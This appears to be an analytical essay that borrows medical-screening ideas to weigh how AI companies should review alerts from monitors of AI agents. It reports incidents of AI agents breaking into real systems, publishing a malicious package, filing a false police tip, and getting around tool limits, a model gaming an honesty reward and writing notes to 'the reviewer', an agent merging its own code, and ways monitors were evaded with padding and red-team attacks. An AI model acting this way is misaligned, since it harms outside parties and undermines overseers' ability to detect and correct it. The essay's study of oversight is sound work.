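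Feedback on its own may do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward answering "absent" when they learned the right answer after every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. But without feedback, people can drift the other way. In some sorting tasks, they include more borderline examples in a category as clear ones become rare. Reviewers who almost never see sabotage might likewise start escalating careless mistakes, which is another reason to give them a written case definition.

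Evans and colleagues suggest routinely planting known cases to audit the people who read them. In their study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, so no patient was affected. A company could do the same with transcripts. Planting two a week would take up 4% of the reviews and give about 100 tests a year. If reviewers caught 70 of the 100, the 95% interval for their sensitivity would be 60% to 79%. The planted cases would also make real misconduct seem a little more likely to the reviewers.

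### Fatigue and the volume of alerts

Alert fatigue is a separate problem from rarity. People who receive too many similar alerts begin to dismiss them without reading closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a version of this in which users stop paying attention to what they approve because their AI agents ask permission so often. Proposed remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and building pauses into the software.

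Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. A reviewer who sees only filtered alerts may gradually forget what an agent's ordinary work looks like. Their position paper reports no measurements, however, and is mainly about people who supervise an agent while using it, whereas an offline reviewer doesn't have an agent waiting for an answer.

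*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how reviewer fatigue could affect safety. In the model, a guard program scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, then either allows the action or escalates it to a person. Turan assembled 125 actions, most of them hard to judge, and personally labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Wrongly allowing an action that should be blocked carries 50 times the penalty of a false alarm. If the reviewer never tires, the policy with the lowest total penalty for this guard is to escalate almost everything.

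Turan then supposes that the reviewer does tire. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it levels off at 20% from the 65th onward. The guard is safest at an intermediate rate of escalation, because if it escalates too little it allows dangerous actions itself, and if it escalates too much the exhausted reviewer approves them.

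| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the result follows from it. The two-point decline and the 20% floor don't come from observing people, and the formula assumes that reviewers never recover, even overnight. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. If real reviewers declined much more slowly, escalating everything could be the safest policy.

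The model also only partly fits offline monitoring. An offline reviewer can stop after 50 careful reviews and leave the other 457 alerts unread without making the first 50 reviews any worse. Turan's warning applies mainly to teams that feel obliged to clear the queue. Leaving alerts unread is sensible as long as the company counts them as unreviewed, not cleared.

Turan also had three AI personas review the actions, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and strict personas agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), but the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. The 0.52 therefore largely reflects the personas' instructions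 and is little evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. A company can measure that directly by giving the same alerts to two of its own reviewers.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models can do the reviewing, which greatly increases capacity. In Anthropic's search for security incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. People reviewing 50 a week would need about 3,500 years to do the same.

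How much this helps depends on how well the AI reviewer rejects the false alerts that remain. Suppose it reads the 507 alerts in the invented week and passes 90% of the real ones to human reviewers. If it also passes 10% of the false ones, 50 human reviews will include 5.7 real cases on average. If it passes half of the false ones, because it misjudges the same transcripts as the monitor and the filter, they will include only 1.3.

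AI reviewers can also dismiss real cases for the same reason the monitor did. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent cheating on a programming test. The agent had used the command "git log" to look through the project's saved history, which contained the answer. Claude called this "a routine investigation step", and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. A human reviewer might have missed it too, but a thousand people probably wouldn't all make the same mistake, as a thousand copies of one AI reviewer probably would.

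Some of these errors come from what the reviewer reads. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's newer offline monitors would have missed this incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. However, when researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Since the same model judged the evidence better without the agent's explanation, it seems worthwhile to have one AI reviewer read only the actions and results, although it would miss any case that only the reasoning reveals.

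The monitoring model itself has other weaknesses. An employee of METR, the outside evaluator, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline. The best strategy got past the prompt-reading monitor almost every time, whether or not the monitor reasoned before giving its verdict. Anthropic also tested whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would deliberately overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw no sign that it would. But Anthropic describes the test scenarios as probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

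Long transcripts can make AI reviewers less accurate, even though they don't get tired. On the hard version of MonitorBench, the prompt-reading monitor flagged 87% of the transcripts. It flagged 63% when researchers put 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless material before each transcript, and 32% when they added the same amount after it as well. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its normal practice, where the monitor runs many times over one transcript. On Anthropic's own test set, doubling the padding from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens made no difference.

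People still have to check what the AI reviewers dismiss, and these checks use some of the same 50 reviews. If the AI dismisses about 450 alerts a week and staff reread ten of them at random, they will reread 520 in a year. Even if they found no real case, by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of dismissed alerts could still be real, or about 2.6 of the 7.2 cases that pass the filter each week.

### Which alerts to read first

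Reading alerts at random ignores the monitor's scores. If those scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the 50 highest-scoring alerts that pass the filter will contain about five real cases, compared with 0.7 in 50 chosen at random. The order should also depend on severity. An alert with a 1% chance of being deleted customer data should be read before one with a 50% chance of being a skipped test if the deletion would be more than 50 times as harmful. Under a strict ranking, nobody would ever read the alerts at the bottom, so a few of the weekly reviews should still be random.

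Grouping alerts helps when many of them have the same cause. If 200 of the 507 come from one nightly job that deletes temporary files, a reviewer can read three of them and set the rest aside. But a harmful deletion that looks like the nightly job could be set aside unread.

Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, groups and ranks agents' actions without a list of what counts as misconduct. It relies on comparison. If one model has found a way to cheat on a test, its transcripts should contain some type of action that other models' transcripts mostly lack.

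The tool first splits each transcript into single actions. An AI model summarises each action in general terms, so that two agents searching for a function in different projects get similar summaries. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and calculates for each point on the map:

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

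It suggests a reading order that favours points that have a large difference and are far from anything the reviewer has already seen, so the reviewer doesn't get ten copies of the same action. A person then decides whether each action is a problem.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of programming tests. On average, the first confirmed cheating appeared at about position 1, 4 and 3 in the tool's order, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order, which is 6 to 23 times earlier. One of the three problems, found in Commit0, was new. Commit0 asks agents to rewrite code that has been removed from a project, but the project's saved history still contained the original code. After the organisers fixed this, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50% to 18.8%.

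These results measure how soon a reviewer meets the first example of a problem, not how many cases the reviewer finds. The cheating was also fairly common: on one test, reading the saved history made up 2% of the model's actions, enough to form a visible cluster on the map. Ten cases among a million transcripts would probably form no cluster, and if every model cheated in the same way, comparing them would reveal no difference. Hodoscope therefore seems better suited to finding new patterns of behavior than to catching a single serious act. Such findings can then improve the monitor. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the cheating they had found to the instructions of weaker AI judges, the judges' AUROC rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

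## Weigh the cost of following up an alert

Opening an alert may take only a few minutes, but following it up can be much more burdensome. Newman and Kohn write that follow-up medical tests generally have much worse costs and risks than the first test. A test for hidden blood in the stool is harmless, but a positive result leads to a colonoscopy, which occasionally perforates the bowel. A positive result can also do harm without any further procedure. Steelworkers missed more work after learning that they had high blood pressure.

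Treatment can do harm even when the test was right. Some people who have had a heart attack develop extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. Doctors used to look for these heartbeats and prescribe drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial found that the death rate was nearly three times higher among patients who took the drugs. Newman and Kohn cite an estimate of 50,000 excess deaths in the United States.

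Screening programmes count these harms because so many people who test positive are healthy. If the company in the invented week takes drastic action on alerts before a reviewer has confirmed them, it will act against about 69 harmless runs for every real case.

### What follow-up costs a company

Some of these costs are on record at Anthropic. Others are inferences from how monitoring works, and real examples of them may well exist.

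| Cost | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Halted work | Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and some training after real incidents | False alerts would halt work too, if staff stopped an agent before checking |
| Diverted investigators | Staff searched 481 million transcripts, and METR began an independent inquiry | Time spent on trivial cases delays work on serious ones |
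| Loss of privacy | Researchers read about 50 transcripts of internal use a week | Reviewers of customers' agents would see private material, mostly from harmless runs |
| Wrongly suspended accounts | – | Some users would lose access if an alert alone triggered suspension |
| Misdirected retraining | Anthropic discarded three days of training because of a real problem | Retraining on a mistaken or trivial finding could make a model worse |

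In its August 2026 account of its security work, Anthropic reports that it stopped outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. These pauses followed real incidents, so they aren't examples of harm from false alerts, but they show how much work a company may stop when it believes an alert.

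METR's inquiry will run for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. That move should not count as effort spent following up alerts, because it began in April, before the company knew of the incidents, and was mainly preventive.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, meaning that the company does not keep the customer's data. This protects privacy because nobody can read the transcripts later, but it also removes evidence that could clear a user after a false alert. A company that keeps less data therefore has more reason to be careful about what an alert triggers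 automatically.

If the company in the invented week suspended the account behind every alert that passed the filter, it would wrongly suspend up to 500 accounts a week. The same users would probably be suspended repeatedly, because authorised security testing looks suspicious every time. Pausing a single run until someone has read the transcript would be much less harmful.

Retraining is the response most like the heart drugs, because it may suppress the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. If reviewers wrongly treated authorised deletions as misconduct, training on their verdicts could teach the model to refuse legitimate work. Worse, the model could learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning so that training would not reward evasion. It also tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, because that could teach the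 model to hide what it is thinking.

Anthropic lost the three days of training for a better-founded reason. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version of the model that hadn't yet learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

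Being too reluctant to follow up on alerts also does harm. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring, the company was creating tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. A backlog of alerts can therefore disrupt work much more than prompt follow-up would have.

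### Overdiagnosis: real cases that would have done no harm

Unlike a false positive, an overdiagnosed case is real, so even a perfectly accurate test can lead to overdiagnosis.

Thyroid cancer in South Korea is the best-known example. The national cancer screening programme that the government launched in 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but clinics widely offered cheap ultrasound scans, which can detect very small tumours. By 2011, the rate of diagnosis was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. Tumours smaller than a centimetre made up 6% of those detected in 1962 and 43% in 2009.

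*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 as public concern about overdiagnosis grew. Deaths from thyroid cancer did not rise or fall with diagnoses. If the extra tumours had been dangerous, deaths should have risen as they spread, unless treatment cancelled out the increase almost exactly. People with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses, operations and surgical complications, but people with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease.

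Some later evidence seems to conflict with this. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea* reports that mortality among 434,228 patients was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. Doctors may have begun to overlook dangerous tumours. But part of the rise could be due to doctors diagnosing fewer harmless cases, which raises the death rate among patients even if the number of deaths in the country stays the same.

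Doctors can rarely tell which patients they have overdiagnosed. Newman and Kohn point out that doctors would have to leave the disease untreated to find out, and that if they treat it, the patient appears cured. Such patients then become enthusiastic advocates of screening. In *You can't test your way to health*, the physician H. Gilbert Welch argues that the more overdiagnosis a test causes, the more popular it becomes.

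The counterpart for an AI agent is a real overstep that would have caused no harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several possible examples, all of which the company believes had minimal real-world impact. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

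The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model came across a police form about an unsolved killing and submitted a made-up sighting. Its instructions prohibited several actions, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and the police never investigated it.

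In response to cases like these, Anthropic notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The follow-up was almost certainly a greater burden than the actions were. It could still have been the right decision, since the false tip was harmless only because the police ignored it, and the same tendency could do damage elsewhere. A company can often see that an agent's action did no harm but still not know whether the tendency behind it is harmless.

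Overdiagnosis makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose the company in the hypothetical week broadens its case definition to include any case where an agent works around a tool's limits, and 93 of the 500 false alerts now count as real. The weekly incident count rises from about 7 to about 100, and PPV rises from 1.4% to about 20%, but the monitor is the same and following up its alerts prevents no more harm than before.

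To detect this, a company could report serious cases separately and record every harmful incident, however it came to light. If confirmed cases multiply while harmful incidents stay level, overdiagnosis is a likely explanation, as it was in Korea. Better prevention could produce the same pattern if agents had also become more dangerous, so the comparison works best over a period when the agents and their permissions changed little.

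### Would it be better not to look?

Companies now sell whole-body MRI scans to healthy people, and most medical experts advise against them because so many of the findings are harmless. The obvious reply is that people could have the scan, act only on the most alarming findings and ignore the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*, a blog post by a psychiatrist, tests this reply with rough figures for 1,000 scans:

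- 680 people have a clear scan.
- 300 have mildly concerning findings, and further tests eventually help four of them.
- 20 have very concerning findings and get a biopsy. Ten of these have a serious disease, usually cancer, and four benefit from finding it early.

The eight people who benefit gain about four years of healthy life each, or 32 in total. The scans and follow-up cost $2.7 million and take 6,200 hours of the patients' time, and the anxiety and side effects remove about five years of healthy life. With the hours converted as well, the post's estimate is $108,000 per healthy year gained, close to the $100,000 that health economists often treat as the limit of good value.

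Acting only on the worst findings would make the programme less cost-effective, because the scan itself accounts for most of the expense. If nobody followed up the 300 mild findings, the programme would save $600,000 but lose half its benefit, and by the same figures the cost per healthy year would rise to about $150,000. If the 300 people still learned of their findings and worried about them, it would rise to about $190,000.

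The other side of the dispute doubts that people can leave a finding alone. Welch describes abnormal results setting off cascades of further tests, procedures and complications. A post on Astral Codex Ten partly agrees, saying that some patients told they have a slow-growing cancer will go from doctor to doctor until one agrees to treat it, and that doctors paid per procedure have a reason to agree. The post concludes that a scan might be worthwhile for a rich person who wouldn't become anxious or make rash decisions, but suggests that fewer people fit this description than think they do.

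A company can ignore mild findings more easily than a patient can. It can write down its thresholds in advance and have the filter discard anything below them, so nobody sees a mild alert and feels obliged to act on it. Ignoring these alerts also wastes little money, because running a monitor over one more transcript is probably much cheaper than having a person read it.

But a company may not keep to its thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. Those thresholds are for releasing and restricting models, where a great deal of money is at stake, so a company may find it easier to keep to a rule about which alerts to open.

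Outsiders also influence what a company can ignore, and a finding that someone saw and set aside can later look worse than one nobody noticed. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the false tip unacceptable, although the tip had done no harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure. A letter to Anthropic from Congressman Greg Casar's office cites an OpenAI team that saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, which nobody escalated as significant.

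The case for monitoring agents but acting only on the worst findings therefore seems to hold for conduct that stays inside the company and is easy to undo, such as skipping a test on code that a person will review. It doesn't hold for conduct that affects outsiders, because they will expect to hear about it, however small the harm. A company could set a high threshold for following up internal conduct and a low one for external conduct. It should still read a random sample of the alerts it discards to check that they really are mild.

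### Is there an effective response?

For a monitor, Wilson and Jungner's principle of an accepted treatment depends on what the company can do after confirming a case.

Anthropic described its process in April 2026. Staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack, a messaging service, and decide how much effort to spend on it. They are more likely to assign a large team to a major problem, as they did for reward hacking, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. An investigation may lead them to:

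- reverse the consequences of the action, then look for similar actions and reverse those;
- change security settings or monitors to prevent a recurrence in the short term;
- change how they train future models;
- study the root cause, and possibly publish what they find.

This is a sensible list, but Anthropic had evaluated only its equivalent of the screening test, not of the treatment. It stated that it had not evaluated how well its investigations caught misaligned models or found effective remedies. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment, but thought they might miss subtler forms where the evidence was ambiguous.

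The 2026 security incidents give some idea of how well follow-up works. In July, Anthropic reported that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable contrary evidence, and regretted relying so heavily on what the model had written about its own beliefs. The first investigation had underestimated the problem even though the company knew exactly which transcripts to study. Anthropic corrected the error within six weeks, which is encouraging, but few alerts will get that much attention.

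Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it is less certain that retraining works. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, although it found that adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning.

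Some behaviour may have no effective remedy at present, but an alert about it could still be useful, for instance as a reason to restrict the agent's access. If the company would do nothing differently after confirming a case, the only practical reason to send such alerts to reviewers is research.

### When an alert is worth reviewing

A simple rule follows from weighing the cost of a review against the harm it might prevent. Let H be the harm a real case would do if nobody intervened, s the share of it that is still preventable when the reviewer opens the alert, and C the cost of a review. On average, a review is worthwhile if:

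**PPV × H × s > C**

Dividing both sides by PPV gives the preventable harm needed to break even, H × s > C / PPV. After the filter in the invented week, PPV is 1.4%, so the preventable harm from a real case must exceed the cost of about 70 reviews, or about $7,000 if each review takes $100 of staff time. If only half of the harm is still preventable, the total harm from the case must exceed about $14,000.

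| What reviewers read | PPV | Preventable harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert from the monitor | 0.09% | about 1,100 reviews |
| Alerts that pass the filter | 1.4% | about 70 reviews |
| Alerts that pass a filter letting through 0.4% of false alerts | 14% | about 7 reviews |

The rule optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every real case and that a false alert costs nothing beyond the review. If reviewers miss 30% of real cases, as the radiologists in the mammogram study did, the break-even point rises from 70 to about 100. If one false alert in 20 also leads someone to halt harmless work, at a cost equal to 20 reviews, the average cost of a false alert rises by about one review and the break-even point doubles to about 200.

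PPV should exclude overdiagnosed cases here, because their H is close to zero. The broader case definition described earlier gives an apparent PPV of 20%, which would imply that a case need be worth only about five reviews. But serious cases would still make up 1.4% of the alerts, so each would still need to be worth 70 reviews.

When reviewers have time for only 50 of 507 alerts, the company pays wages for each review and also gives up the chance of finding something in another alert. If the harm at stake is very large, nearly every alert will pass the break-even test, so the test won't help the company choose which ones to review. The company then has to rank the alerts by expected preventable harm or pay for more reviewers.

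Doctors face the same choice when they decide which patients to treat on the basis of an uncertain prediction. Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a method for this in *Decision curve analysis*. It starts from the threshold probability, the chance of disease at which treating and not treating would be equally good. A doctor who would do a biopsy if the chance of cancer were at least 10% is implicitly accepting nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. If p is the threshold probability, the method scores a test by its net benefit:

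net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

N is the number of people tested. The last factor converts false positives into the same units as true positives. At a threshold of 10%, for example, each false positive cancels one-ninth of a true positive.

For alerts, the threshold probability p is C / (H × s), the break-even rule rearranged. If the preventable harm from a case is worth 200 reviews, p is 0.5%, and each false alert subtracts 1/199 of a real case from the net benefit. The table shows the net benefit of three arrangements in the invented week, multiplied by N to give cases per week. It assumes that reviewers read every alert and recognise every real case. The stricter threshold cuts the monitor's false-positive rate to 0.1%, leaving 56 alerts after the filter, of which 5.6 are real.

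| Preventable harm from one case | Every alert from the monitor | Alerts that pass the filter | Stricter threshold, then the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | −195 | −3.0 | 4.6 |
| 200 reviews | −41 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 reviews | 4.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 20,000 reviews | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

Reading nothing scores zero, so a negative figure means the company would do better not to review those alerts. The stricter threshold is best for a modest harm because it wastes the least time, but for a grave harm it's worth reading all 10,000 alerts to avoid missing the 1.8 cases that the filter discards.

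Plotting these scores against the threshold probability gives the decision curve. Its main advantage is that the company needs only a plausible range for the harm a case would do, since it could hardly estimate the exact harm of sabotage. If one arrangement is best across the whole range, the company can choose it despite the uncertainty. When the best choice changes within the range, as it does here, the company could use different thresholds for different behaviours, with a high one for skipped tests and a much lower one for agents that could delete customers' data.

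## Check whether earlier detection prevents harm

How much harm a reviewer can still prevent after opening an alert depends on four times. Suppose an agent's job is to tidy a company's storage.

| Time | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | The transcript first contains enough evidence for the monitor to flag it | Monday 09:05, when the agent switches off a database's backups |
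| Irreversible | Nobody can undo the harm any more | Monday 09:20, when the agent deletes the database |
| Flagged | The monitor raises an alert | Monday 11:00 |
| Found anyway | Someone would have noticed without the monitor | Friday 11:00, when an engineer needs the data |

The lead time is the gap between the last two, which here is four days. However, the data had already been gone for 100 minutes when the monitor raised the alert. To save it, someone would have had to stop the agent between 09:05 and 09:20. A monitor can have a long lead time and still always raise the alert too late to prevent the harm.

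Detecting the problem four days earlier may still prevent later losses. If the agent does the same job on a different database every morning, it will have deleted five by Friday at 11:00. Stopping it on Monday saves four of them, so 80% of the harm is still preventable when the alert arrives. If the job runs only once, none of the harm is preventable by then, and the earlier alert only lets the company tell its customers sooner.

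An alert also prevents no harm until someone acts on it. If nobody acts until Thursday at 11:00, the agent will have deleted four databases and the company can save only the fifth. Programmes should therefore measure lead time up to the response as well as up to the alert.

### How early detection flatters the figures

Cancer statistics often report the share of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. Prospect's *The dark side of early diagnosis* (2018) explains how screening can raise this share without helping anyone. A man learns at 66 that he has cancer and dies of it at 70. If screening had found the cancer when he was 62 and treatment had still failed, he would also have died at 70, but he would have counted as a five-year survivor. His survival would look longer only because it was measured from an earlier date, an effect called lead-time bias.

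The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose an agent publishes a password on the 1st of the month, and an outsider uses it to break in on the 15th. Without the monitor, an engineer would have noticed the password on the 12th, but the monitor flags it on the 2nd. In either case, the report goes to the wrong team and nobody changes the password. If the company counts an incident as contained when no harm follows within a week of detection, it will count this one as contained only because the monitor flagged it earlier, although the break-in happens on the same day either way.

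It's safer to measure time from the agent's action, and to count harm per million transcripts instead of per detected case. Prospect's figures for breast screening show how much the denominator matters. Of 200 women who don't attend screening, doctors diagnose 12 with breast cancer and four die of it. Of 200 who attend, doctors diagnose 15 and three die. Screening appears to cut the death rate by two-fifths among diagnosed women, from 33% to 20%, but the cut is only a quarter among all 200 women. The two results differ because screening also finds cancer in three women whom it would never have harmed.

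Length bias is a separate problem. A scan can detect a slow-growing tumour for years before it causes symptoms, while a fast-growing one may appear and spread between two scans. Screening therefore finds a disproportionate number of slow-growing tumours, and patients with these would have had better outcomes anyway.

A review that runs once a night has the same bias. The table shows how often it could catch misconduct before the harm became irreversible, assuming that the misconduct began at a random time, the review always recognised it, and someone responded at once.

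| Time from first sign to irreversible harm | Share that a nightly review catches in time |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 100% |
| 6 hours | 25% |
| 15 minutes | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.01% |

A nightly transcript review can flag a ten-second deletion, but too late to prevent it. The deletion is still in the transcript, unlike a tumour that has come and gone between scans. A nightly check that looks only at a system's current state can miss quick misconduct altogether. For instance, it would have missed the agent in Transluce's study that merged its own code, because that agent had already restored the approval rule.

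Suppose that in one year, 100 cases take 48 hours to do harm and 100 take 15 minutes. The monitor's nightly review interrupts all the slow cases and about one of the fast ones. Cases it caught early would have far better outcomes than cases it caught late, and a company might credit the monitor with the whole difference. But engineers had two days to notice each slow case, and might have stopped many of them without the monitor.

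### The timeline of Anthropic's four incidents

The four security incidents at Anthropic are a rare case where outsiders can reconstruct most of these times. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A configuration mistake gave the models access to the real internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
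|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside party's systems |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
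| 24 July | The review has found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the three organisations affected |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR |

The July review found three incidents in only a day, but the earliest was already at least twelve weeks old. Nobody had been looking in the meantime. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

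Nobody can calculate the lead time, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have noticed them. The review came too late to prevent any of the break-ins, but it let the victims secure their systems and stopped further tests from running with the same mistake.

Faster monitoring could have done more, because the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. By Anthropic's numbering of the actions in the transcript, Claude Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package by action 69 of 1,881, but it spent most of the run trying to register an account and didn't publish until about action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, a reviewer would have had roughly 7 to 24 hours to stop it.

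Claude Opus 4.7 left much less time to intervene. It spent most of its run on the fictional target, then started attacking a real company with a similar name at about action 1,816 of 2,074. By action 1,841 it was downloading users' email addresses, which on the same assumption was between 7 and 25 minutes later. It deleted a user's account about 70 actions after that. A person alerted half an hour after the attack began would probably have been too late to protect the addresses, but might have saved the account. These estimates are rough because actions vary in length, but the first window was probably many times longer than the second.

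### The January incident as an interval case

In cancer screening, an interval cancer is one found after a negative result and before the next scheduled test. Programmes count these cancers to learn what screening missed. The January incident closely resembles an interval cancer because the July search finished without finding it, but the search never read the transcript and so never gave it a negative result.

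With this case included, the July search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75% (95% interval 19% to 99%). The 75% may be too high, because it leaves out any incident still undiscovered.

The company learns most from an interval case by working out which step missed it. The monitor may never have received the transcript, or may have given it a low score. The filter may have discarded the alert, or a reviewer may have closed it. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a more accurate monitor would not have helped with the January incident. The company should also record how quickly the harm occurred. If the harm took minutes in most interval cases and days in most detected cases, length bias is probably making the programme look better than it is.

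### From alert to halt

OpenAI has published several response times, measured from different starting points. Its monitor reviews sessions of its staff's coding agents within 30 minutes of the session's end, according to IT Brief UK. That is quick for a ten-minute session, but if an agent did something harmful in the first hour of a 34-hour session, the review could come more than 33 hours later.

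OpenAI set a different target for alerts while it trains and tests its models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system surfacing concerning activity. If a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the alert goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

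Stopping when in doubt protects against a slow or indecisive investigation, but it also halts some harmless work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring itself adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The system in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. If the alert and the investigation each took the full half hour, the whole response would take about 61 minutes, and the halt would be only 1% of that. In the storage example, the agent would stop at about 10:06, 46 minutes after deleting the database.

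Making the halt faster would barely change this, but removing the human decision to halt would. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A similar rule about backups would have stopped the storage agent within about a minute of 09:05.

An alert may also fail to stop anything. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) cites an alert that did not trigger the expected stop as one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. A company can test for this with unannounced drills in which staff plant an alert and time how long the agent keeps running.

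### Blocking an action before it happens

If the deletion command is the first sign of trouble, even a 35-second delay is too long. A live blocking monitor checks each action before it runs. Anthropic built a classifier of this kind after its incidents. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's longer-term plans also include blocking actions before they run, according to AI News.

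Anthropic tested afterwards whether several live safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it found in July.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking by users | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, which vets an agent's actions in the coding tool Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |

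The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic built those monitors in response to these incidents, so it would have been surprising if the monitors had failed on them.

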